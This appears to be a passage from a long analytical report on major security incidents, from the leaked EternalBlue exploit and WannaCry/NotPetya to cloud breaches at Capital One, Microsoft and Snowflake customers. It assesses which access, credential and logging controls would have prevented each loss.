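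The shipping company Maersk spent up to $300 million replacing tens of thousands of computers and servers, according to Fortune (2018). Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the attack closed ports around the world and damaged American firms such as the food company Mondelez. It also cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine.

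In February 2018 the British government and then the White House attributed NotPetya to the Russian military. The four-sentence American statement called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history" and put the damage at billions of dollars, but gave no evidence. Russia denied responsibility and noted that the attack had infected Russian computers too. Those infections are weak evidence of innocence, because a worm spreads to any vulnerable machine it can reach. Bossert had made the same point about WannaCry, which hit Russia and China hard. He said the pattern of victims depended on how good their defences were and was little guide to the attacker's intentions. ESET's estimate is better evidence of intent, because the attackers chose to release NotPetya through software used in Ukraine.

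### Why a patched flaw did so much damage

NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, sent critical alerts in March and April 2017 telling organizations to install the patch. The health department had no formal way to check whether they had. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 of the 236 trusts before the attack, and none had passed, but it had no power to make a trust fix anything. Every infected NHS organization had unpatched or unsupported Windows machines.

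Most of the NHS devices that WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. The March patch had been available for 59 days before the attack, but nobody had installed it on those machines. Old, unsupported software was the smaller part of the problem. Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP in 2014, and the British government had told NHS trusts to have plans to leave XP by April 2015. CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), a US government alert issued after the leak, warned that unsupported software was particularly at risk.

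The National Audit Office found that organizations could also have protected themselves, whether or not they had patched, by managing the firewalls between their networks and the internet. Amyas Morse, who led the office, called WannaCry "a relatively unsophisticated attack" that basic security practice could have prevented.

NotPetya was harder to stop because it had a second way to spread. On each computer it infected, it collected login details that Windows held in memory and used them to log in to other machines on the network, even those patched against EternalBlue. Suppose a company has patched 999 of its 1,000 computers. WannaCry can infect only the unpatched one. If NotPetya infects that computer, and an administrator with access to the other 999 has recently logged in there, it can use the administrator's login details to reach all of them.

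Many machines remained unpatched even after the publicity around WannaCry. A month after the attack, and about two weeks before NotPetya, Shodan still found 91,081 systems on the public internet with the flaw that EternalBlue exploits, though DoublePulsar infections had fallen to 16,206.

### What the leak added

After Microsoft published its patch, capable attackers had 31 days before the Shadow Brokers released an exploit in which they could have compared the old and new versions of Windows, found the flaw and written their own. Yet Check Point's sensors recorded the first large wave of attacks a week after the release, which suggests that the finished tool caused it. The evidence is limited, since careful attackers could have used their own exploits unnoticed during that month, and others might have produced a reliable one by the summer even without the leak.

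EternalBlue was also better than most attackers could have made. The NSA had overcome the crashes of its early years, and the leaked version was reliable enough to spread WannaCry to hundreds of thousands of computers. The attackers' own work on WannaCry was poorer. Victims who paid did not get their files back, and as word spread, others stopped paying. A stranger could also switch the worm off by registering a web address. Bossert thought the attackers wanted havoc more than profit, which would explain the payment system but not the kill switch.

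At the briefing, a reporter asked Bossert whether North Korea could have carried out the attack without the Shadow Brokers' release, and he did not answer directly. He later said WannaCry was "cobbled together" from parts its makers had not entirely created themselves, but he also said the North Koreans had taken a vulnerability and "modified it into a weapon". The second description understates the leak's contribution, because the Shadow Brokers had published a working weapon.

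The leak probably mattered less for NotPetya. Russia's military had the people and money to build or buy good exploits, and the worm's password theft did not depend on EternalBlue. The exploit saved the military work and made the worm spread faster. The leak helped attackers with fewer resources more, because they could download a network exploit for free. By May 18, Check Point had seen another package, EternalRocks, that combined several of the leaked tools.

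### Should an agency keep a flaw secret?

An intelligence agency that finds a vulnerability can tell the vendor, who will patch it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it. In the United States, officials from several agencies make that choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, weighing the flaw's intelligence value against the danger to everyone who uses the product. "Equities" here means competing government interests. Bossert said the government disclosed almost 90 percent of the vulnerabilities it found.

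The 90 percent figure counts a minor bug the same as a flaw in every Windows computer, so it doesn't measure how dangerous the 10 percent kept secret are. When another reporter asked whether the WannaCry flaw had been part of that 10 percent, Bossert replied that it predated the administration.

He argued that keeping some flaws secret is worthwhile because agencies use them for narrow purposes, and what they learn sometimes lets them identify an attacker or privately tell a company that it has been hacked. A government that discloses every flaw loses those sources, while its rivals keep theirs. The 2017 RAND study also partly supports secrecy, since outsiders typically took years to find the flaws it examined. If nobody else is likely to find a flaw soon, keeping it secret does the public little harm.

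That last argument assumes the only danger is that someone else will discover the flaw independently. Neither the Shadow Brokers nor APT31 needed to discover anything. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made this objection two days after WannaCry began, in a blog post quoted in Fortune (2017). He criticized governments for "stockpiling" flaws they often could not protect, and compared the leak to a theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military.

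The comparison both helps and hurts his case. A thief can fire a stolen missile only once but can copy a stolen exploit without limit. However, the exploit's owner can get the vendor to issue a patch that makes the exploit useless against every machine that installs it. An army can't disable a stolen missile this way, nor can an AI company disable stolen weights.

Some people inside the NSA recognized the danger early, and officials discussed whether the EternalBlue flaw was serious enough to reveal to Microsoft, according to the Washington Post report quoted in Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017). Techdirt criticizes the agency for disclosing the flaw only when it could no longer prevent the release.

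Bossert denied that the NSA was to blame for the attack but accepted that the government needed to protect its tools better. He added that Smith had come to appreciate the process once the administration made it more transparent. Microsoft supported the attribution to North Korea, but that doesn't mean it agreed with the policy that supplied the exploit.

A stronger defence of the NSA is that some organizations that ignored a patch for 59 days would have ignored an earlier one too. But the files suggest that the NSA had these tools by about 2013, when Microsoft still supported Windows XP. If it had disclosed the flaw then, XP would have received the fix in an ordinary update, and most Windows 7 machines would have had four years to install it, during which owners replace computers and reinstall software. What the NSA learned with EternalBlue in those years remains secret, so the public knows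 much more about the harm secrecy did than about its benefits, and can't judge which was greater for this flaw. It does know that the agency failed to keep control of the exploit, as secrecy had assumed it would.

### The Baltimore claim

In May 2019 ransomware disabled Baltimore city government computers. The New York Times, citing security experts briefed on the case, reported that the malware had used EternalBlue. Baltimore Brew's *Microsoft sounded alarm two years ago about NSA hacking tool* (2019) repeats the claim. The Times linked the incident to a wider pattern of attacks on local governments with tangled networks and out-of-date software. Two Maryland members of Congress, Chris Van Hollen and Dutch Ruppersberger, asked the NSA for a briefing. Ruppersberger later said the agency had told him it had no evidence that EternalBlue played a role.

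The claim was plausible, since Baltimore's systems were of a kind that often lacked the patch, but it remains unproven. A missing patch means only that EternalBlue could have worked there. To prove that it was used, investigators would need to find traces of the exploit from the time of the attack and link them to the people who installed the ransomware. The exploit had been public for two years by 2019, so a second intruder could have left it on the same network. The Times cited anonymous experts who did not publish such evidence, and a denial from the agency that lost the tool is hardly independent.

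Baltimore had had more than two years to install the patch. Even if there had been proof that the attackers used EternalBlue, the city's failure to update would have mattered at least as much as the NSA's failure to keep the exploit secret.

### How fast attackers move now

Defenders have had less and less time since 2017. Google's researchers found that the average interval between the release of a patch and the first known exploitation of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response business Mandiant, estimates minus seven days for 2025.

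A negative average means that exploitation began before the patch on average, but not necessarily for most flaws. If attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after, the average is minus seven days, although the second vendor's customers had more than two weeks to update. The average also leaves out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have exploited.

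The security company VulnCheck instead measures from the day a flaw is published in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) covers 884 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025. Attackers had exploited 28.96 percent of them on or before publication day, up from 23.6 percent in 2024. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that the share fell to 23.43 percent of 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, while the median time from publication to known exploitation dropped from 120 days to 80.

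So fewer of the exploited flaws were under attack from the start, but attackers reached the typical one sooner. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026) that the publication date is an imperfect measure of when defenders could have known about a flaw. VulnCheck's median of 80 days and Google's average of minus seven days are compatible because they count from different events and a few very early attacks can pull an average far below the median.

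AI tools have begun to add to the number of known flaws. The catalogue grew 45 percent faster in the first half of 2026 than in the preceding six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose 10 percent. Garrity identified 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI, of which 14, or 1.3 percent, were confirmed as exploited, about the same rate as for other flaws. He warned that the figures for recent flaws will rise, because evidence of exploitation often surfaces long after a flaw is published.

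EternalBlue shows what these statistics can miss. The NSA first used the flaw years before the patch, and the first large wave of attacks came 38 days after it. A measure of first exploitation counts only the NSA's use, but an ordinary hospital was in little danger from the NSA and in great danger from the later wave. Still, the trend leaves less time to install updates. A recent US government directive, which Garrity cites, recommends patching especially dangerous flaws within as little as three days.

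### Coruna: from spies to thieves

Criminals got EternalBlue because someone published it, but they got Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit that may have come partly from the contractor Trenchant, without any public release. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) shows that each of the kit's users in 2025 was less selective than the one before. The surveillance company's customer used it only in highly targeted operations, and the suspected Russian spies attacked only selected iPhone users in one region. The criminals, who operated from China, attacked any visitor with a vulnerable iPhone, regardless of location, and searched the phones for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details.

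The kit worked on software that Apple had released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google captured the first parts in February 2025, 13 months after Apple had fixed the flaw they used to get into the phone. As with WannaCry, people who had installed updates were safe, but an exploit that no longer worked against careful targets could still be used against everyone else. That may be why such a kit becomes available second-hand. Google said it did not know how Coruna had changed hands, but it thought the case pointed to an active market in used exploits.

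Each new user also increased the risk of exposure. The criminals once deployed a test version that left the exploits and their internal code names readable, and Google recovered the whole kit. Google's researchers warned that several groups now had advanced techniques they could combine with newly discovered flaws, so the kit still had some value after Apple's patches.

The kit's origin is less certain than how it spread. iVerify, a phone security company, had tracked the kit independently, and its *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) states that the United States built it and that someone later leaked or stole it and resold it. Google's report does not attribute the kit to the United States. iVerify's co-founder Rocky Cole was more cautious, telling Help Net Security that it resembled earlier frameworks from groups affiliated with the US government. That resemblance is consistent with the accounts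 of the former Trenchant employees, but code can also look American because someone captured and reused it, as APT31 did with an NSA exploit.

Two weeks after the Coruna report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) described a second set of iPhone exploits that multiple surveillance vendors and suspected state-sponsored groups had used in separate campaigns since at least November 2025.

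## How cloud settings and keys exposed what they were meant to protect

EternalBlue and Coruna worked only on machines with particular software flaws, but cloud customers can lose data without any flaw when someone makes a file public, gives a program too much access, or protects an account with only a password. Five well-documented cases from 2017 to 2024 each involved a different failure. The last one described below, the theft of a Microsoft signing key, was a failure of key management rather than a wrong setting.

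In at least four of the five cases, an outsider noticed the problem before the organization that had caused it did. This is partly because a company that finds its own open storage can close it without telling anyone, so the case may never become public. But the owners' monitoring had also failed, in one case for almost three years.

### Army intelligence files in public storage

On September 27, 2017, Chris Vickery, a researcher at the security company UpGuard, found an Amazon S3 bucket that anyone could open by entering its web address. The address contained "inscom", the abbreviation for the US Army Intelligence and Security Command. According to UpGuard's *Black Box, Red Disk* (2017), a visitor could see 47 files and folders and download three of the files.

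The largest file was a copy of an entire computer, including its operating system and hard drive, that any other computer could run. UpGuard thought the Army had probably used it to receive Defense Department data remotely. Most of that data was inaccessible without a connection to Pentagon systems, but parts of the drive were marked "Top Secret" and "NOFORN", which forbids sharing even with allies. The drive also held private keys for intelligence systems, belonging to administrators at the contractor Invertix, and scrambled passwords that an attacker can sometimes recover. The other two files were a set of instructions and what seemed to be training material for a program that labels classified information.

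UpGuard called this the first of its finds to include clearly classified information, but Schneier (2017), in *NSA "Red Disk" Data Leak*, pointed out that the files came from an unfinished system for distributing intelligence, contained no raw intelligence, and did not seem to be classified at all. He may well be right about the documents, because a "Top Secret" label on part of a drive can describe what the system was built to hold. UpGuard also sells monitoring services, so it gains from alarming discoveries. The private keys are harder to dismiss because, if they still worked, an intruder could have tried them on other systems, whatever the classification of the files around them.

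UpGuard did not report how long the bucket had been open, whether anyone else had downloaded the files, or what damage the exposure caused. According to Schneier, Vickery told the government in October, so the bucket stayed open for at least a few days after he found it. UpGuard wrote that the Army command then closed it immediately. Schneier noted that the bucket's owner remained unknown. Traces on the drive showed that Invertix, which had since merged into another company, had worked on it, so the bucket may have been an unattended leftover.

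UpGuard had already found the same mistake exposing data from the US Central Command, the US Pacific Command and the agency that analyses satellite images for the Pentagon. Clearances and secrecy rules didn't protect these organizations from an error that any small business could make.

### Capital One's firewall

Capital One, a large American bank, lost data on about 106 million people in 2019 through a program meant to protect it. The program was a web application firewall, which screens incoming requests to a website for signs of attack. The US Justice Department said the firewall was misconfigured and "enabled access to the data" (quoted in CircleID, 2019).

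An outsider exploited the firewall's faulty configuration to reach the bank's cloud storage using the firewall's own access. The storage service released the files because the requests came from an identity the bank had authorized. A firewall that screens web traffic has no obvious need to read credit card applications, so the breach was a failure of least privilege as well as of firewall configuration.

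In July 2019, the FBI arrested Paige Thompson, who had worked as an engineer at Amazon in 2015 and 2016. Prosecutors said Thompson had accessed Capital One's data at various times between March 12 and July 17 (Los Angeles Times, 2019). Capital One dates the theft to March 22 and 23. Both can be correct if Thompson only explored the systems on the other days.

Capital One did not learn of the theft until July 17, almost four months later, when someone who had seen Thompson's posts about it on the software-sharing site GitHub sent the bank a tip. Two days later, the bank confirmed that it had lost data.

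Most of the stolen information came from people who had applied for credit cards between 2005 and early 2019. The loss was much larger because Capital One had kept old applications. The files included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 bank account numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance numbers. In January 2021, a year and a half after the arrest, the bank discovered that Thompson had also taken the Social Security numbers of about 4,700 more people. The government told Capital One that it believed it had recovered the data, and that it had found no evidence that the data was shared or used for fraud.

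Capital One at first expected to spend $100 million to $150 million, mostly on credit monitoring and legal support. It later paid an $80 million penalty to its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and agreed to a $190 million settlement with customers, according to the Associated Press's *A former tech worker was sentenced to probation and time served* (2022).

The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) describes failures well beyond the firewall. The regulator found that, around 2015, Capital One failed to set up an effective way to assess the risks before moving its computing to the cloud. The bank then lacked adequate controls on its network and on data leaving it, and it did not handle alerts effectively. Its internal auditors missed many of these weaknesses. When they did raise concerns, the board in some cases failed to hold managers accountable. Capital One neither admitted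 nor denied the findings. In announcing the penalty, the OCC (2020) credited the bank for how it had notified customers.

Capital One defended its use of the cloud, arguing that this type of vulnerability can occur anywhere and that the cloud had let it diagnose and fix the problem quickly. Two days from tip to diagnosis is fast, but the bank learned of the problem only because an outsider reported it.

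According to the Justice Department's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*, a jury found Thompson guilty of seven federal crimes in June 2022. Thompson had also used other people's cloud computers to mine cryptocurrency. A judge sentenced Thompson to time served and five years of probation.

### One sharing link and 38 terabytes

Microsoft's AI researchers shared image-recognition models through a public GitHub page. The page linked to a download on Azure, the company's cloud storage service. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed permission built into a web address. Anyone who has the address can use that permission without an account or password.

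The person who creates such a link chooses which files it covers, what its holder may do with them, and when it expires. This link covered the entire storage account, gave full control over everything in it, and was valid until 2051. Wiz, the cloud security company that found the exposure, reports in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the account held 38 terabytes of private data alongside the models. The data included backups of two employees' computers, which contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 people.

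The researchers first published the link on July 20, 2020, with an expiry date of October 5, 2021. When a link expires, someone has to decide whether people outside still need access. On October 6, 2021, someone extended the link by 30 years. Wiz reported it on June 22, 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later, so it had been public for almost three years. Copying all 38 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would have taken about three and a half days.

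Microsoft regularly scans its public code pages for exposed secrets, and the scan had already detected this link. However, Microsoft (2023) acknowledged that it had wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm. It has since corrected the error and widened the scan to catch any link with excessive permissions or a distant expiry date.

Microsoft concluded that the exposure put no customer data and no other internal services at risk. It did not explain how it had ruled out use of the passwords and keys in the backups, or say whether anyone besides Wiz had used the link. Wiz noted that Azure records the use of such links only if the customer turns on logging for that storage account. Neither company estimated the financial cost of the incident.

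For an AI company, permission to overwrite model files deserves as much attention as permission to read and copy them, because a person who can overwrite a model can decide what everyone else downloads. Wiz pointed out that the shared models used a file format that can contain code, which runs when someone loads the model. An attacker could therefore have replaced a model with a malicious copy, and researchers who followed Microsoft's instructions would have run the attacker's code on their own computers. Wiz did not report any sign that this had happened.

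A safer file format removes the hidden code, but an attacker can still alter the weights to change how the model behaves. In an AI company's internal storage, the same permission could let an intruder sabotage a training run or delete the only copy of a checkpoint. A limit on outbound data would not detect any of this, because the attacker takes no data out.

### Passwords without a second factor

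Snowflake runs a cloud service where companies store and analyse data. In 2024 criminals logged in to the accounts of about 165 of its customers with real user names and passwords.

Mandiant, which investigated the thefts, found that the passwords came mostly from infostealers, malicious programs that collect saved logins from infected computers. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reports that those computers did not belong to Snowflake. The Stack quotes Mandiant's finding that the credentials for at least 79.7 percent of the accounts the criminals used had leaked before the campaign began, the earliest in November 2020.

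An old password gives a criminal access only if it still works and no other check blocks the login. The affected accounts did not require multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity, such as a code from the user's phone. Mandiant also found that many customers had not changed their passwords for up to four years, TechTarget reports. The customers had not restricted logins to trusted networks either, so a criminal could sign in from anywhere.

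CyberScoop reports that Mandiant began its investigation on April 19, 2024, with stolen data from a database it could not identify. By May 14 it had connected several victims to Snowflake, and on May 22 Mandiant and Snowflake informed law enforcement. Mandiant dated the first activity to April 14, but US prosecutors later said the conspiracy began in February and ended in October, months after the first public warnings.

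In August 2026 a 26-year-old Canadian, Connor Moucka, pleaded guilty to four charges over the thefts. According to the Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider*, Moucka and others took terabytes of information, including passport numbers, bank details and payroll records, and threatened to publish it. They collected more than $2.5 million in ransoms. In at least one case they returned to a company to demand more money, which illustrates how little protection a victim gets by paying to have a copy deleted. The companies lost over $9.5 million, not counting the harm to their customers, at least 100 million people.

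Krebs (2026), in *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions*, lists Ticketmaster and the retailer Neiman Marcus among the targets. He also reports that Moucka admitted taking the call and text records of more than 100 million AT&T customers. After the thefts, Snowflake required stronger passwords and two-factor authentication.

### The signing key that opened every mailbox

A stolen signing key is far more dangerous than a stolen password or token, which normally gives access to only one account. When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft issues a token and signs it with a secret key. The email service checks the signature and trusts whatever the token contains. Anyone who obtains the key can therefore forge tokens for any user the key covers, without knowing any passwords.

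In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 did this to read the mail of US officials. Investigators link the group to the Chinese government. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a panel of US government and industry experts at the request of the Department of Homeland Security. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before the Secretary of State travelled to Beijing. The Board did not estimate the financial cost, and the main loss for the US government was the content of the mail.

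This was a failure of Microsoft's key management, not a customer's misconfiguration. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and intended to retire it in March 2021. It replaced the keys for its consumer services by hand, but stopped doing so altogether after the manual process contributed to a major outage in 2021. It had no automatic warning about old keys still in use, so the 2016 key remained valid more than two years after its planned retirement.

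A software flaw let the key reach more accounts than it should have. The key belonged to Microsoft's consumer services and should never have given access to company or government email. But Microsoft had begun to publish its consumer and business keys through one shared service and had not adequately updated the code that was supposed to tell them apart. Together, the key and the flaw let the group enter essentially any account in the world on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

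The State Department noticed unusual activity in its mailboxes on June 15. It had paid for a premium licence that logged every access to them, and its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to search the log for anomalies. The rule had raised false alarms before, and these alerts could have been false too, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day. Capital One and Microsoft's AI researchers also had warnings, or systems that could produce them, so the decisive difference may have been that the State Department's staff followed up on the alerts.

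Few if any of the other victims had bought the same premium log. When the Commerce Department asked Microsoft for its records, Microsoft could start logging from that day but had not collected the earlier data. British victims had the same problem. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later reproduced part of the attack and concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving traces in the premium log. Every victim would have had that evidence if Microsoft had recorded it by default.

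Microsoft disabled the key in late June, but it did not know how the group had obtained it. It investigated 46 hypotheses, from a dishonest employee to a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023 it said that a crash in 2021 had probably left a copy of the key in a diagnostic file, which Microsoft then moved to a less protected network where the group had compromised an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realized that it had never found a file containing the key. It told the Board this in November but did not correct its public statement until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions.

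That leaves Microsoft in much the same position as the NSA after the Shadow Brokers leak, at least as far as the public knows. The Board considered an unexplained loss far more serious than an explained one, because the company cannot tell whether it has closed the way in. Microsoft still suspected a link to the 2021 intrusion, but had no direct evidence that the group took the key then. In that intrusion, the group had compromised the computer of an engineer at a company that Microsoft then bought, and Microsoft gave the engineer access to its network without detecting the compromise.

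The theft also shows that the size of an AI company's weights gives them only limited protection. A signing key is tiny, and someone who holds one may be able to request files as a trusted employee or program. Moving the weights out would still take time, but the storage service would treat every request as legitimate.

### Customer error or bad design

Cloud providers split security work with their customers under what they call "shared responsibility", and the division depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare computer must patch the operating system, while a customer of a hosted email service manages little beyond its own accounts and settings.

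Under this division, customers were responsible for the Army storage, Capital One's firewall and the stolen Snowflake passwords, while the provider alone was responsible for the signing key. The State Department had no setting that would have blocked the forged tokens, and it could detect them only because it had paid extra.

Public descriptions often don't distinguish between hacking a cloud provider and hacking its customers' accounts. The Justice Department's announcements say Thompson hacked into Amazon Web Services and Moucka hacked a cloud storage provider, although the details in both concern customers' accounts. CircleID, by contrast, headed part of its Capital One coverage "Don't blame AWS".

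The harder dispute is over whether "customer error" is a fair name for a mistake that the provider's design made easy. Microsoft and Wiz took opposite sides over the 38-terabyte link. Microsoft insisted that there was no vulnerability in the sharing feature and that people must create and handle such links carefully, like any other secret. It recommends that a link should last an hour or less. Wiz replied, in effect, that the feature encourages carelessness:

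- A link can last for any length of time. The one on GitHub had been extended by 30 years, roughly 263,000 times the recommended maximum.
- The user's own browser creates the link, so Azure keeps no record of its existence and an administrator has no list to check.
- The storage account continues to look private.
- To cancel one link of this type, the owner has to replace the key that signed it, which also breaks every other link signed with that key.

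Microsoft replied to the last point that customers can attach a link to a policy and then cancel that link separately. This is true of a different type of link, which Wiz also recommends, but not of the type Microsoft's researchers had used. The two companies therefore agree on most of the facts but differ over whether a provider should offer the dangerous type so freely.

Wiz has the stronger argument, mainly because the researchers who made the mistake worked for Microsoft, which built the feature. They still chose the widest scope, full control and a lifetime of decades, so better instructions for customers are unlikely to be enough. Wiz sells tools for finding such links, but its technical description does not depend on its commercial interest, and Microsoft did not dispute it.

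Snowflake's case supports the same conclusion, though less strongly, because the customers lost the passwords and could have turned on a second factor themselves. But when about 165 organizations leave the same protection off, the provider's decision to make it optional is part of the explanation. In June 2024 Snowflake was still "developing a plan to require" stronger controls. Its later decision to enforce them suggests that it could have done so earlier, though that would have inconvenienced customers and required changes to programs that log in automatically.

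Amazon's 2023 block on public access to new buckets was a similar change. An owner can still make a bucket public, but has to remove the block first, so a single careless setting no longer exposes the bucket's contents. The change addresses the kind of mistake that exposed the Army's files, but it would not have protected Capital One, where the request came through a program the bank had authorized. A safe default also would not have fixed the problems the regulator found with auditors and directors.

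Safe defaults can disrupt services, and people under pressure to keep a service running will postpone a security measure that regularly breaks it. Microsoft stopped replacing signing keys because replacement had helped cause an outage. The owner of an Azure storage account faces a smaller version of the same choice, since cancelling one bad link can interrupt everyone who uses the good ones. Providers can reduce the pressure to postpone by making key replacement automatic, as Microsoft had already done for its business keys.

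The Board applied the same reasoning to access logs, recommending that cloud providers supply a minimum set as a routine part of the service, at no extra charge. When logs cost extra, a customer must predict before an intrusion that it will need them, and most of the victims in 2023 had not.

### How common such faults are

These cases show what can go wrong but not how often. A count of incidents leaves out every open bucket that nobody noticed or reported. An internet scan can find public storage but can't determine whether the owner meant to publish it, and it would have missed Microsoft's account, which looked private from outside. Companies that publish counts often sell products or services to fix the problem. In 2020 the NSA judged misconfiguration to be the most common cloud vulnerability, but that was before Amazon and Snowflake changed their rules.

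More recently, Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, which draws on the company's own security teams and on Mandiant's investigations, found that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its active exploitation fell from weeks to days in the second half of 2025. This finding concerns software flaws in the cloud, so it doesn't measure how common wrong settings are. Google also saw attackers continue to focus on stealing data.

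## Which controls would have stopped each case

After a theft, almost anyone can name a control that would have prevented it. The claim is credible only if it meets three conditions:

- The control existed at the time, and the custodian could have used it.
- It would have broken the chain of events that led to the loss.
- People would plausibly have kept it switched on.

The third condition depends mostly on how much the control interrupts ordinary work. Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer signing keys after doing so contributed to an outage, but few people notice losing a permission they never use.

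In the table, "would have stopped" means the control meets all three conditions. "Would have slowed" means it would have made the loss smaller, later or harder, or that it could have broken the chain but people would probably have bypassed it. "No effect" means the control did not yet exist or the loss did not depend on anything it guards. "Unknown" means the public evidence is inconclusive. Each mark is for what would have happened if the custodian had added that control and changed nothing else.

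| Case | Fewer copies | Least privilege | Two-party authorization | Limits on removable media and outbound data | Short-lived credentials | Second factor | Private by default | Central logging with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow Brokers (NSA) | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| NSA tools copied by Chinese groups, if captured in use | would have slowed | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
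| Martin and Pho (NSA) | unknown | would have slowed | would have slowed | would have slowed | no effect | no effect | no effect | would have slowed |
| Schulte, Vault 7 (CIA) | would have slowed | would have slowed | would have slowed | would have slowed | would have slowed | no effect | no effect | would have slowed |
| Williams (Trenchant) | no effect | would have slowed | would have slowed | would have slowed | no effect | no effect | no effect | would have slowed |
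| Army storage | unknown | would have stopped | unknown | unknown | no effect | no effect | no effect | would have slowed |
| Capital One | would have slowed | would have stopped | unknown | would have slowed | no effect | no effect | no effect | would have slowed |
| Microsoft sharing link | would have slowed | would have stopped | unknown | would have slowed | would have slowed | no effect | no effect | would have slowed |
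| Snowflake customers | would have slowed | would have slowed | unknown | would have slowed | would have slowed | would have stopped | no effect | would have slowed |
| Microsoft signing key | unknown | would have slowed | unknown | unknown | would have stopped | no effect | unknown | would have slowed |

The marks are judgments, and another reader could fairly move some by one step, but all five "would have stopped" marks are in cloud cases. Martin, Pho, Schulte and Williams had legitimate access and plenty of time, so each could have looked for a way round any single control. Stopping people like them requires several controls working together. After Vault 7, the CIA's Task Force recommended extra protection for zero-day exploits and hacking tools, including separating "knowledge, tools, and people" and enforcing strict need-to-know access.

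Private storage by default is not marked "would have stopped" for any case because Amazon started blocking public access to new buckets years after the Army case.

Microsoft's sharing link met the first two conditions for short-lived credentials and failed the third, because someone extended its expiry date.

### Capital One and least privilege

According to an FBI agent's sworn statement in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (Martini, 2019), the intruder obtained credentials for the firewall's role, used them to list more than 700 storage folders, and copied data from those the role had permission to read.

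The relevant control already existed, since Amazon's customers could limit what each role could list and read. Krebs on Security (2019) reported that Amazon also offered other protective services, most of them optional extras.

Least privilege would also have stopped the theft. According to Martini, the role did not normally list folders. Capital One's logs also show that, in a period of more than six months, the role opened one of the stolen files only on March 22, 2019, the day of the theft. The firewall therefore seems not to have needed permission to list folders or read those files. Removing the permission to list folders would have forced the intruder to learn their names some other way. The copying would have failed without permission to read the files, even if the intruder had known every name.

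The firewall did not need the permissions that the restriction would have removed for its normal work, so the bank could have kept the restriction in place. An administrator in a hurry might later have restored those permissions, but a periodic review could have caught that. Dark Reading's *Capital One Breach Conviction Exposes Scale of Cloud Entitlement Risk* cites an MIT Sloan case study that found it "very likely" that the bank's access controls were insufficient and concluded that periodic reviews could have prevented the incident.

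The logs that Martini describes cover one command and one file, so the role may have needed some other folder, such as one for its own records, and least privilege would have allowed it that access. Short-lived credentials would not have stopped the intruder. A role's credentials are already temporary, and the intruder used this role on March 22 and again on April 21, so anyone who could get through the firewall could apparently get new ones.

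### Vault 7 and two-party authorization

Two-party authorization was already a familiar idea when Schulte copied the CIA's archives in April 2016. The NSA had begun introducing a version of it in June 2013, after its contractor Edward Snowden leaked classified documents. That version required two people to be present in data centers and machine rooms, so it would not have stopped Schulte, who used an administrator session he had left open on a server.

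A different version of the rule would have made the system refuse to restore administrator rights, or to copy a whole archive from the backups, until a second person approved. Schulte would then have needed an accomplice, but only if staff had individual accounts and developers could not change the approval system. The center's staff shared administrator-level passwords, so he might have been able to log in as a colleague and approve his own request. It isn't publicly known whether the center's network could have enforced such a rule in 2016.

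The center probably would not have kept two-party authorization anyway, because its developers valued speed and collaboration and would have had to interrupt one another for routine maintenance. The CIA's Task Force found that "resource choices and cultural resistance" had delayed activity monitoring on networks like theirs, even though monitoring doesn't interrupt anyone. Two-party authorization is therefore rated "would have slowed". The Task Force put more weight on the missing monitoring and server audits, which it said could have deterred, detected "and possibly prevented" the theft.

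Shorter sessions might have been as effective with less trouble. If the server had closed Schulte's session automatically, he would have had to log in again after losing his rights. The shared passwords again make it doubtful that this would have stopped him.

### How long the losses went unnoticed

| Case | From the first known loss or exposure to the alarm | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake customers | 5 days by Mandiant's dating, about two months by prosecutors' | Mandiant, which had found stolen data |
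| Microsoft signing key | weeks | the State Department, a customer |
| Capital One | 117 days | a stranger, by email |
| Schulte, Vault 7 | 321 days | WikiLeaks, by announcing the leak |
| Microsoft sharing link | almost 3 years | Wiz |
| Shadow Brokers | about 3 years, if the theft was in 2013 | the group itself, by publishing |
| NSA tools copied by Chinese groups | about 3 years for Buckeye, 6 or 7 for APT31 | security companies |
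| Williams | up to 3 years | not public |
| Pho | about 5 years | not public |
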